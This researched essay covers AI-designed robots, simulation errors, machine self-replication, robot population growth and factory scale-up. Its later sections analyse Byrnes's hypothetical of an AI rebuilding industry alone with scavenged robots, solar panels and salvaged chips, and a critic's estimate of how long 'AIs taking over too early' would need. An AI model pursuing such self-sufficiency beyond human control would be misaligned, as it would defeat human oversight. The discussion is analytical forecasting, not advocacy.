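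Lin and colleagues also printed tools for two of the tasks, and a real arm used them to hold up a phone and shape dough. The arm made a sesame pancake too, using a different tool for each step. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the real arm would succeed.

Researchers have also built and tested grippers designed in simulation. *Computational Design of Customized Tendon-Driven Origami End-Effectors for Enveloping Grasp* (2026) describes folded grippers, each designed for a single object, such as an apple or a mustard bottle. The designs became simpler and more compact as the computer search went on, and the team tested the final versions on a real arm. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) cites earlier work in which a computer chose a soft gripper's stiffness and grasping positions together. The result beat manual designs in physical tests, but the paper notes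 that most research of this kind is about how robots move around, and that work on handling objects is at an early stage.

A hand is harder to design because it has to do many jobs. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026), by researchers at the University of California San Diego and Amazon, describes a program that searched for a two-fingered hand that could reproduce people's thumb and index finger movements, using more than 4 million frames of them. Its best design has six independently driven joints and followed the recorded fingertip positions with an average error of 0.24 millimetres. The error was 7.4 millimetres for XHand, a commercial hand also listed with six such joints, and 31 millimetres for the Inspire hand.

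The comparison favors the new hand because the program designed it specifically for this measure, which didn't include strength or touch. The team printed the hand in one piece and attached motors, and a person controlling it remotely used it to pick up a thin napkin. But someone had to clean up the computer model before printing, and the printed joints can wear or break under heavy loads.

The same project also designed simpler hands for single movements, such as inserting a key. A learned search method found a good design in about 30 minutes, while an older method hadn't matched it after five hours. Language models can also propose hands, and *Lang2Morph* (2025) requested 90 printable designs for 30 tasks. Because candidates are so easy to generate, the main problem is finding out which ones are useful. *PACT* (2026) points out that earlier work on generating hands hadn't tested a buildable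 hand with a controller that learns from demonstrations, so good fingertip tracking may not lead to good autonomous performance.

The most informative results on more complete robots come from *Bridging Language and Physics* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 designed flexible robots that bend when motors pull on cables. Almost none of its designs ran properly in a simulator when it was simply asked for one. After GPT-5 was given the simulator's error reports to make corrections, 96% of the designs were valid, and about 27% could do their task after training.

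Each design took about nine minutes and cost $0.73 in model use, so a successful one cost about $2.70, not counting the training of its controller. In simulation, 79% of the designs for pushing a button worked, but only 7% of those for opening drawers did, and none could brush a wall with controlled force. The team built three of the best grasping and catching robots, and all three worked. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

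Other results for whole bodies are harder to interpret. In *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model designed robot bodies together with the rewards used to train them, and its designs beat human ones on eight tasks. But Chen and colleagues describe the robots as fairly simple crawling robots in simulation. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) presents a design agent that writes down lessons from its searches and reuses them on new kinds of robot. This could save time in later projects if the lessons also hold outside the simulator.

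### Why simulation misleads

Some designs that do well in simulation are impossible to build. Chen and colleagues found simulated cables that passed through parts of a robot's body, and motors with huge gear ratios but no extra size, weight or heat. *VLMgineer* (2025), a project on designing tools, told its AI to keep parts to a few grams at most, even if this was unrealistic, because light parts made the arm's movements easier to calculate.

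Programmers can fix errors like these by adding rules, but contact is harder to simulate accurately. When two hard objects touch, the force between them can rise from nothing to a high value in less than a thousandth of a second. Many simulators let the objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, as if there were a spring between them. A peg sinks into the side of its hole if the spring is too soft and bounces away if it is too stiff. How a real peg moves may also depend on a burr too small to appear in the model.

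Simulators usually represent friction with a single number for each pair of surfaces, but real friction changes with water, dust and wear. A gripper that presses just hard enough to hold a dry bottle would succeed in a simulation with dry surfaces but drop a wet bottle in the real world.

Soft materials can move in many more ways than rigid ones. A simulator divides a cloth or cable into small pieces and estimates how each one bends and rubs against the others. A small error in stiffness can put a fold in a different place, which then changes every later step. Wear is even harder to simulate because it depends on grit, grease and tiny flaws in the metal. Most robot simulators leave it out, so a simulated gearbox doesn't degrade with use.

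Searching through many designs makes these errors worse, since some designs score well only because of mistakes in the simulator. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 designs would work, and that the simulator passes all 10 but also 5% of the bad ones. About 60 designs pass, and only one in six of them works once built. The simulator is still useful, because the workshop has to build only about 60 designs instead of 1,000.

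Better simulators would reduce the number of failures. Guo's work with GPT-6 Astra shows one way to improve a simulation, by adjusting it to match recordings of a real robot. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to create simulated environments and training data. Engineers can also test designs across a range of friction values and keep only those that work across the whole range. But this testing doesn't help with effects the simulator leaves out, such as wear.

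### Ordinary engineering or slow testing

Binder thinks better robots mostly require ordinary engineering, which could be done during the several years it would take to build factories. The first designs therefore wouldn't have to be perfect. The AIs running the early robots could report exactly what was going wrong and design replacements.

Inference Magazine argues that the time needed to build prototypes and test them physically would limit how fast even a superintelligence could improve robots. A very capable AI should need fewer rounds of testing but would still need some. For example, it could propose how to arrange the sensors in an artificial skin, but simulating the skin would be a poor substitute for a month of intense use.

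Inference Magazine and Binder disagree partly because they have different robots in mind. Inference Magazine asks what it would take for robots to do every job a person can do, and looks at research funded by the British agency ARIA. One team has a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, which could give robots a sense of touch. Another is making artificial muscles from layers of liquid droplets that contract when a current is applied, and a third is using magnets in place of a gearbox. Researchers have to make and test samples of such materials to learn how they behave. Binder needs only robots that can do most industrial work, and many of those could use existing parts.

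For these more ordinary robots, a month-long test isn't much of an obstacle. If each round of design and testing takes three months, three years of factory building leave time for 12 rounds. If each round made a hand last 30% longer, its life would grow by a factor of

1.3¹² ≈ 23,

from 300,000 grasps to about 7 million. The 30% is only an assumption, and gains usually shrink as the easy fixes run out, but even half as much improvement per round would make the hand last about five times as long.

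If factories go up while the robots are still being designed, a design change can make the factories' moulds and cutting tools useless, because these are made for particular parts. A fault that takes two years to appear could also be in every robot built by then. Makers can limit the damage by designing joints and hands as units that are easy to swap, but they would still have to produce all the replacements.

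Binder's argument is more convincing for arms, grippers and rugged construction robots, where engineers already know what kinds of parts to use. Inference Magazine's is more convincing for durable touch sensors and small, strong hands, which decades of effort haven't produced. Binder's timetable also relies on human help with the hardest jobs. Without that help, an AI would have to make and test new parts with the same crude robots it was trying to improve.

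## Whether crude machines can make better machines and copies of themselves

Engineers in the early nineteenth century made accurate machine tools using only files, scrapers and rough lathes, so a crude robot could in principle make parts more accurate than its own. But the engineers had to measure carefully and work slowly, and a robot would have to do the same.

### Flat surfaces from rough tools

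Machine tools need flat surfaces to slide along, and engineers need them to measure against. The first flat surface is hard to make because checking flatness normally requires another flat surface. The usual method was to rub two iron plates together until they fitted. Quality Magazine points out that this only makes the plates match. Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains that one plate can be convex and the other concave, and they will still fit together and look flat.

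The Manchester engineer Joseph Whitworth solved this by using three plates, as his former employer Henry Maudslay had done.

1. Spread a thin film of blue dye on plate A and rub plate B against it. The dye shows where the plates touch, which is at the high spots.
2. Scrape a little metal off the high spots by hand, and repeat until A and B touch evenly all over.
3. Do the same with B and C, then with C and A, and keep going round until every pair fits.

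To see why this works, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when a bulge on one fills a hollow of the same size on the other, so

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, and *c* + *a* = 0.

If A and C both fit B, they must have the same shape. If they also fit each other, neither can have a bulge or a hollow, so all three plates are flat. A twisted plate can pass this test, so the engineer also turns the plates by 90 degrees and checks them again.

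*The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 paper, calls this the only way to make a true plane from scratch. Any of the three plates can then serve as a standard for making more. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, Maudslay's surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, which is accurate to about 0.00025 millimetres.

Scraping works even though nobody can position a scraper that accurately. The worker only has to find the high spot to within a millimetre or so, and the depth of the cut depends mostly on how hard the worker presses. Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) calls the process slow but notes that it takes no precision tools. A robot arm with a camera could probably find the blue patches. Pressing evenly would be harder, judging by how badly GPT-6 Astra did at pushing a plug into a socket.

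### Lathes that made better lathes

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On a screw-cutting lathe, which Maudslay helped to develop, a long screw moves the tool along the bed, so any error in that screw is copied into every screw the lathe cuts. But machinists used lathes to make better lathes by correcting the new parts before using them.

One way to make a better machine with a crude one is to average out the errors. A long nut grips many threads of a screw, and its position depends on all of them. If the nut grips 25 threads and their errors are random, the error in its position is a fifth of a single thread's error, since √25 is 5. A lathe with this nut can then cut a more even screw than the one that drives it.

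Another way to get an accurate part from a crude machine is to make several and keep the best. Suppose a worn lathe turns shafts with a typical error of 0.1 millimetres. If a machinist makes ten, the best will usually have an error of around 0.01 millimetres. The machinist needs a gauge about ten times as accurate as the lathe to identify that shaft, and throws away the other nine.

Without measurement, errors build up instead. If each robot copies its parts from those of its builder and adds a random error of 0.1 millimetres, the typical error after *n* generations is

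0.1 × √*n* millimetres,

which comes to 0.5 millimetres after 25 generations. If the tool always cuts 0.1 millimetres too large, the errors all add in the same direction and reach 2.5 millimetres. But if every generation measures its parts against the same standard, the error in the 25th generation is still about 0.1 millimetres.

The surface plates used as a standard of flatness also need maintenance. Weinhoffer warns in a blog post that repeatedly using a gauge on the same spot can spoil a plate's flatness, as can a temperature change of a few degrees. A workshop with three plates can restore them by scraping them again.

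So copies need not lose accuracy with each generation if somebody measures them. A good gear must be accurate, but its steel must also be hard enough to keep its shape under load, which takes the right alloy and careful heat treatment.

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Bootstrapping requires making whole machines as well as better parts, and some people have argued that no machine could copy itself even in theory. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes one such argument. To build a copy, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

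The mathematician John von Neumann answered this question in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, by describing a machine with three working parts and a set of instructions.

- A builder makes whatever the instructions describe.
- A copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them.
- A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the duplicate instructions into the new machine.

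The instructions describe only the builder, the copier and the controller. They don't have to describe themselves, because the copier duplicates them, which avoids an endless regress of descriptions. Living cells similarly both read and copy their DNA.

Von Neumann also thought that machines below some minimum level of complexity could make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could make their equals or something more complex. The disagreement about Byrnes's robots is similar, with one side expecting each generation to be worse than the last and the other expecting progress. Nobody knows where the minimum lies for real industry. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

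The theory also leaves out most of the work of building a machine. Von Neumann's machine sits in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of floating parts and only has to pick them out and join them. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) add in *RepRap* that he ignored fuel and energy, and that by one estimate the chassis alone has 32,000 parts.

Self-copying is trivial if the parts are complete enough. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Jones and colleagues report that in 2003 a real robot assembled a copy of itself from ready-made modules in 135 seconds.

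The important measure is therefore what engineers call closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply for itself.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team worked out what a self-copying factory on the Moon would need. A 100-ton "seed" would land and unpack itself over a year. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of it into paving slabs. Other machines would extract metals from the soil, cast and cut parts, and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would then make 100 tons of new machinery a year, enough for a second factory.

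The team produced a sketch, not a design that anyone could build. Its estimates of the power the seed needed ran from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, a 24-fold range. But it did calculate how closure depends on raw materials. For each chemical element in the machinery,

soil needed per kilogram of machine = share of the element in the machine ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered).

The soil in the study is 13.2% iron and 0.00144% copper, and the team assumed that the factory could recover 93% of each. If half of a machine's weight is iron, the factory needs about 4 kilograms of soil to get the iron for each kilogram of machine. If only a thousandth of the weight is copper, it needs about 75 kilograms of soil to get the copper for that same kilogram.

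The rarest elements therefore determine how much soil the factory needs. A factory that used 18 elements could reach full closure with 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. One that used 84 elements, based on what American industry consumed, needed 2,984 kilograms. Yet every version the team examined passed 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and send the rest from Earth. Space engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

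Robots on Earth would find materials easier to get, since scrapyards contain refined copper. They would still need the vitamin parts, which they can't make themselves.

A factory may also have the right equipment but too little of it. Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether the factory can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Every machine that fills a gap may itself contain new kinds of part. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds, and that making each kind requires half a new kind on average. The total is

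1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000 kinds.

A finite set of machine types can, with people's help, make every type in the set, because the world's machines already do this. If making each type required at least one new type, the set would never be complete.

### Printers that print printers

In the RepRap project, which began at the University of Bath, Jones and colleagues designed a 3D printer to print as many of its own plastic parts as possible, and for everything else they chose parts that people could buy cheaply. They preferred printing to cutting metal partly because cutting machines need massive cast bases to withstand the cutting forces, and these would be hard for a small machine to copy.

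In May 2008, a RepRap printer made all the printed parts for a second one except a belt tensioner, which the second printer made in 20 minutes. The second printer worked as well as the first. The design includes adjusting screws, so a person can set up a copy to be as accurate as its parent, and Jones and colleagues argue that RepRaps therefore don't get worse from one generation to the next. But the setup still requires a person, using callipers that the printer didn't make.

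The printer made 48% of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% counting them. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), a thesis by Ed Sells, discusses a figure of 94% for a more developed printer. Even then, printing the motors, the heating element and some of the electronics would not be possible until the far future. The RepRap project later put the share at 70% on its website and expected future versions to print circuits, though not the chips in them.

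| System | Share of its own parts | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine | None, since it only assembles | All parts and energy |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100% in principle, though 90–95% looked cheaper | In the cheaper version, chips, ball bearings and precision instruments |
| First RepRap printer | 48% by number, or 13% with fasteners | Motors, electronics, metal rods, fasteners and a person to assemble it |
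| More developed RepRap | 94%, as a projection | Motors, some electronics, the heating element and a person to assemble it |

The rows use different measures, mass for NASA's figures and number of parts for RepRap's. Neither measure reflects how much the missing parts matter. For example, a printer can't move without its chips, even though they weigh almost nothing.

RepRap printers spread mostly without copying themselves. About 4,500 RepRaps and related printers existed by 2010, and nobody knew how many had come from other RepRaps. Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners printed more printers, because factories could make them for less. An AI with access to ordinary factories would have the same reason to buy its robots, so self-copying would matter mainly if those factories had stopped.

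### Byrnes's robots from scrap

Byrnes's argument is about that situation. In the version described earlier, one robot builds a second from old car parts. In another exchange, he imagined that everyone on Earth had died at once, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann that ran on one chip with a solar panel and controlled two robots. Each extra chip and panel the robots scavenge can run another copy of the AI, and each robot they build adds another pair of hands.

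The critic expected the power grid to fail within days and the AI's equipment to stop working within weeks or months. Byrnes replied that the AI in his scenario didn't use the grid. He said that solar panels work for decades, and that if one robot breaks, another can repair it. Home panels often shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries and wire. The critic then agreed that such an AI could rebuild industry, though only slowly and painfully.

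Byrnes also pointed out that students had spent about $20,000 to build fingerless robots that could make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. This supports his claim that crude grippers can do useful work. It is weaker evidence that robots could build other robots, because the students could buy parts from ordinary shops and assemble them by hand. Building a robot is rung 4 work, which today's robots mostly can't do. Byrnes's scenario assumes a much better controller than any that exists.

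That still leaves the objection that every generation loses reliability and finesse while the work wears out the original robot. Some of the loss is avoidable. A camera can correct for a crooked arm, and a fifth-generation robot can have a car motor as good as the first robot's, since both motors came from the same factory. But the robots would presumably use the best scrap first, leaving later generations with rustier motors and less suitable gears, or parts the robots had made themselves.

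### How many working copies each robot makes

Whether the robots multiply or die out depends on *R*, the number of working copies that a robot makes in its lifetime. Their numbers grow if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. For a robot that spends all its time on this work,

*R* = (working life ÷ time to build one copy) × share of copies that work.

Suppose a robot works for 2,000 hours before it breaks down for good, takes 800 hours to build a copy, and four copies in five work. Then

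*R* = (2,000 ÷ 800) × 0.8 = 2.

The time to build a copy has to include finding the scrap, cleaning it, making tools and maintaining the power supply. If these tasks double the time to 1,600 hours, *R* drops to 1 and the robots only replace themselves. If repairs then double a robot's working life, *R* returns to 2.

To account for the objection, the table reduces *R* by 20% with each generation. It starts with 100 robots and counts only the newest generation each time.

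| Generation | Robots in it | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 later | 200 | 1.60 |
| 2 later | 320 | 1.28 |
| 3 later | 410 | 1.02 |
| 4 later | 419 | 0.82 |
| 5 later | 344 | 0.66 |
| 6 later | 225 | 0.52 |
| 7 later | 118 | 0.42 |
| 8 later | 50 | 0.34 |

*R* drops below 1 at the fourth generation after the first. The robots quadruple in number and then die out, though someone who saw only the first three rows might expect thousands. Early success would therefore be poor evidence that the process could last.

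The robots would keep multiplying if *R* stopped falling before it reached 1. If better measurement and repairs held it at 1.2, for example, their number would double about every four generations until some resource ran out. *R* could rise if the AI improved the design as it went. Byrnes and his critics therefore disagree about the starting value of *R* and its trend, and nobody has measured either.

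A 2026 model treats the same threshold more formally. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, define a production-feedback number for humanoids that help to make more humanoids:

*P* = (*r* ÷ *δ*) × *e*^(*Ka*).

Here *r* is the rate at which one robot contributes to making new ones, *δ* is the rate at which robots retire, and *a* is the number of robots in some convenient unit. If each robot contributes half a new robot a year and lasts four years on average, *r* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.25, and the first part of the formula equals 2, the same as *R*. *K* determines whether robots become more or less productive as their number grows. Growth sustains itself only while *P* is above 1.

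With a positive *K*, there can be a minimum number of robots below which the whole project fails. A lone robot has to do every job with the same few tools, while a large group can have a foundry, a wiring bench and a repair shop. Suppose *r* ÷ *δ* is only 0.8, *K* is 0.5 and *a* counts robots in thousands. *P* then reaches 1 at

*a* = −ln(0.8) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.45,

or about 450 robots. A group of 100 would dwindle and a group of 1,000 would grow, though each robot was equally good. *K* could also be negative, for instance if the scrap got harder to find, and growth would then level off.

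Zaccone and colleagues had no data on robots making robots, so their formula can't predict when this will happen. They expect that early generations might fail disproportionately often, and that maintenance and better designs would later make the robots last longer. The critics assume the opposite. I find this expectation plausible for a project backed by working factories, where engineers can replace a bad part with a better one, but less plausible for robots in a scrapyard.

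Luck also matters more when there are few robots. If each robot has a 20% chance of breaking before it finishes its first copy, a project that starts with one robot has a 20% chance of failing at that point. With ten robots that break independently, the chance that none finishes a copy is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million, so an AI that planned ahead would have no reason to start with only one.

### When one part runs out

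*R* can stay above 1 for years and then collapse because a single kind of part has run out. A reducer, the precision gearbox at a joint, is a good example, because it is hard to make and each robot needs many. If an AI has salvaged 10,000 of them and each robot needs 30, it can build

10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333 robots.

This limit holds even if the robots can make every other part themselves. Starting with ten robots, the AI would reach it after about five doublings.

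Reducers also wear out. If a set lasts five years, 333 sets provide about 1,670 years of robot work. The AI could run 333 robots for five years or 100 robots for nearly 17, but either way it would have to learn to make reducers before the last set wore out.

Partial success at making them helps a good deal. If robots can make a share *c* of the reducers they need, then

number of robots = salvaged reducers ÷ (reducers per robot × (1 − *c*)).

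If 90% of the reducers were homemade, the same 10,000 salvaged ones would support about 3,330 robots, and at 99% about 33,300. But the homemade ones have to last nearly as long as the salvaged ones. If they wear out in a tenth of the time, the robots will need ten times as many, and making them could take all the time the robots were supposed to spend building more robots.

An AI could also design robots that need fewer reducers. An arm on a cart needs about six, so 10,000 reducers would be enough for 1,666 such robots. Joints that move slowly could instead use a car's worm gear or a chain and sprockets, which would be less accurate, though a camera could partly correct the errors. The stock of 10,000 is also small compared with the roughly 30 million reducers in the world's 5 million factory robots, if each has six, but taking those would mean dismantling arms that could have made new parts.

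Most mechanical parts have cruder alternatives. Bearings can be bronze bushes instead of steel balls, and motors can be larger and less efficient. Robots could make these cruder versions in a fairly simple workshop and improve them over time, much as Maudslay and Whitworth did. Computer chips are an exception, because no crude version would run a modern AI.

### Running on salvaged chips

Byrnes and one of his critics agreed that chips would be a much bigger limit than solar panels. Byrnes suspects that at least one of the several kinds of solar cell would be fairly easy to make. He expects the AI to rely on salvaged chips for a long time. It could take graphics processors, which run most AI models, from people's homes, and he thinks large data centres hold hundreds of millions more.

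How far salvaged chips go depends on how much computing each robot needs. Participants in these debates differ enormously on this. One suggested that the computer in a self-driving car would be about enough for one robot. Byrnes mentions people who seem to think that controlling each robot in real time will always take at least 10,000 high-end processors, which he doubts. A million salvaged processors could run

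- a million robots at one processor each,
- 125,000 robots at eight each, or
- 100 robots at 10,000 each.

Today's best controllers, such as GPT-6 Astra, are among the most expensive that robots could use. But many robots could share one large model if smaller models handled most of their movements. The fast control loops in the joints need only cheap chips, like those that run car engines and washing machines.

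Power also limits how many processors the AI could run. A data-centre processor can draw 700 watts. A 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 60 watts over day and night, so one processor running continuously would need about 12 panels and enough batteries for the night. An AI with a million processors would need around 12 million panels. A few robots would have to visit a great many roofs to collect them, though the AI could begin with a hundred processors and expand.

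Salvaged chips would eventually fail, too. Byrnes cites reports of graphics processors lasting for decades, and he expects the AI to keep them cool and free of dust. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in about 13 and a half years. Once salvaged chips ran short, the AI would have to make new ones.

### Could simpler machines make chips?

Chip makers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, they print a pattern that controls where material is added or removed. The most advanced factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines anyone makes. Byrnes suggests using electron-beam lithography instead, in which a narrow beam of electrons draws the pattern directly. This gives better resolution with much simpler equipment, but it is far slower, so he imagines millions of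 these machines in warehouses covering square kilometres. People would never pay for that, but an AI might build it if it couldn't build the faster machines.

The slowness follows from how the method works. Light exposes a large area at once, while a single beam has to deliver a set amount of electric charge to each spot in turn. The time for one layer is

time = charge per area × area ÷ beam current.

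A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres. Suppose the beam has to cover 30% of it, with a typical charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a current of 10 nanoamperes. Then

time = (0.0001 × 700 × 0.3) ÷ 0.00000001 = 2.1 million seconds,

or about 24 days for one layer of one wafer. An extreme ultraviolet machine prints about 200 wafers an hour, so it would take nearly 117,000 single beams to keep up with it. Ten such machines would correspond to more than a million beams, which fits the scale of Byrnes's warehouses. Some electron-beam machines use thousands of beams at once and are much faster, but they are also much harder to build.

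An AI that only replaced its broken chips would need far fewer machines. Suppose a processor has 20 layers that need the beam and coarser methods can print the rest. Each wafer then takes about 486 days of beam time. A thousand machines running all year would finish about 750 wafers, or about 22,500 processors if each wafer yields 30 good ones. If the AI had a million processors and lost 5% of them a year, it would need about 2,200 machines to make the 50,000 replacements. Byrnes is probably right that the beam's slow speed alone wouldn't stop it.

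Accuracy is harder to achieve because silicon expands when it warms. One degree stretches a 300-millimetre wafer by nearly 800 nanometres, while the finest features on a chip are a few tens of nanometres across or less. For 24 days, the machine would have to hold its temperature very steady or keep measuring marks on the wafer and correcting its aim. This is closed-loop control again, but there is no blue dye to show the errors, and those that matter are tens of thousands of times smaller than the error of about a millimetre that a worker was allowed in placing the scraper.

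Printing the pattern is also only one stage of the work. The AI would still need extremely pure silicon, light-sensitive or electron-sensitive coatings, corrosive gases, vacuum pumps, furnaces, machines that implant atoms in the silicon, and rooms almost free of dust. Electron beams don't simplify any of these. Each has its own suppliers, and some of what their employees know has never been written down.

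The number of steps makes small mistakes costly. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each one succeeds 99% of the time, the share of good chips is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

At 99.9% per step, it rises to 61%. A new plant with crude equipment would start nearer the first figure, or well below it, and a faulty chip usually can't be reworked. Engineers raise the figure by measuring wafers after each stage and tracing the faults, which an AI might do very well. But every experiment would still have to run on the slow machines. At 24 days a layer, a wafer with 20 such layers would spend 16 months under the beam before anyone could test a finished chip. The AI could shorten this by testing small patches instead of whole wafers.

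Older kinds of chip would be a more sensible start. The chips that control motors can have features a hundred times larger than those of an AI processor, which is large enough to print with a lamp and a patterned glass plate. An electron beam would have to draw the pattern on the plate only once, and the plate could then print thousands of wafers. Conventional chip makers already make plates this way. These simple chips couldn't run the AI, but they would let it save the salvaged processors for work that needs them.

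The AI would have to do all of this before the salvaged hardware wears out. If it started with a million processors and lost 5% a year, it would have about 215,000 after 30 years, plenty to run a research programme and a fleet of robots. After 300 years, it would probably have none. Byrnes's critic, before conceding the point about solar power, guessed that AIs taking over too early would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Byrnes thinks the AI would have all the time it needed. It could make its processors last longer by keeping most of them switched off in dry storage, but it would then have less computing power for learning how to make new ones.

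## How fast robot numbers could grow

An AI that could buy from working factories would have little reason to build robots from scrap. The number of robots would then depend on how fast people, and later the robots themselves, could expand those factories. Estimates range from a few million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 to a whole economy that doubles every year. They differ largely because researchers assume different things about who does the work.

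All of these estimates are for robots that can do most manual jobs, which today's can't. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd expects lower demand while robots are still clumsy, though he notes that warehouse work and many other jobs don't need human dexterity. A reader replied by asking whether existing robots might be too clumsy for the tasks that limit robot production. If so, it might take a decade or more to start making 10,000 good enough robots a year, and none of the growth estimates includes that delay.

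### Expansion run by people

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs and buyers wanted as many as factories could make. They assumed that human engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion. They mostly left out robots that help build other robots, because these would matter only once many were already at work.

Their first method was to look at how much wars had sped up the production of complicated goods. The table shows how many times larger each year's output was than the previous year's, before and after the surge in demand.

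| Product | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

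Denain and Rivière used a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for robots, excluding rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. Quadruped production was already doubling every ten months, so it grew by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, each year. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives about 5.1 a year, or a doubling roughly every five months. Production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots had been growing much more slowly, and the same method gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

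Robot production could grow faster than these comparisons suggest, because demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be far larger than demand for tanks. But it could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The reader who replied to Todd suspected that a 1940s car factory was much closer to an aircraft factory than today's car factories are to an advanced robot factory.

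Denain and Rivière therefore also looked at what robot makers would need, starting with buildings. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months at best in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

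To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour is a small obstacle. The floor space estimate is uncertain because it is based on a factory where Agility Robotics hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume the factory will make 60% of that number, but at the time of their estimate it made at most 500 a year, a twelfth of the assumed output.

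The world already makes enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for many times more robots. Reducers are much scarcer. For each type,

humanoids per year = world output of the part ÷ number in each robot.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 fairly simple humanoids at six per robot. The roughly 2 million cycloidal reducers, at four per robot, are also enough for 500,000. Strain wave gears, the small type that suits wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million. These figures assume robot makers get the entire world supply. With unlimited reducers, they would run short of torque sensors and precise joint-angle sensors at about 1.25 million robots a year.

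Better hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière's simple humanoid has about 22 reducers, and they think one with very dexterous hands could need three times as many. If all 44 extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of that type, and the world's 12 million a year would be enough for only about 214,000 robots a year.

However, reducer makers can expand. They work to tolerances of micrometres, which is much easier than making chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30.

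In their main scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Much of 2028 goes into building new factories. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck, especially with reducers. The wartime growth rates alone would have suggested 10 to 30 million.

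Humanoid production could reach the "clearly achievable" range without accelerating. Denain and Rivière assume that by the end of 2027, its growth will have slowed from doubling every six months to doubling about every nine months. Three more years at that pace would take production from 200,000 a year to 3.2 million.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired humanoids. If production rose steadily to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, about 7.5 million humanoids would exist by then. If production then stayed at that rate, the total would reach 100 million about 12 years after the jump in demand, which is within Lee's range. If production doubled every year instead, the total would reach 100 million about six years after the jump. The timing depends heavily on whether production keeps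 accelerating once robots can do some of the factory work.

### People directed by AI

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought divide what they call the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally machines on the scale of atoms build things much faster than robots can.

An AI could start the first stage without good robots. Workers could wear phones, and the AI could watch and listen through them and give advice as they worked. It could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and keep large projects moving by changing the plan whenever somebody fell behind.

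Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three effects:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which they round to ten times today's physical output.

The first number comes from studies in which the very best workers at a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from similar comparisons between firms. The third assumes that many people who lost desk jobs to AI would move into manual work.

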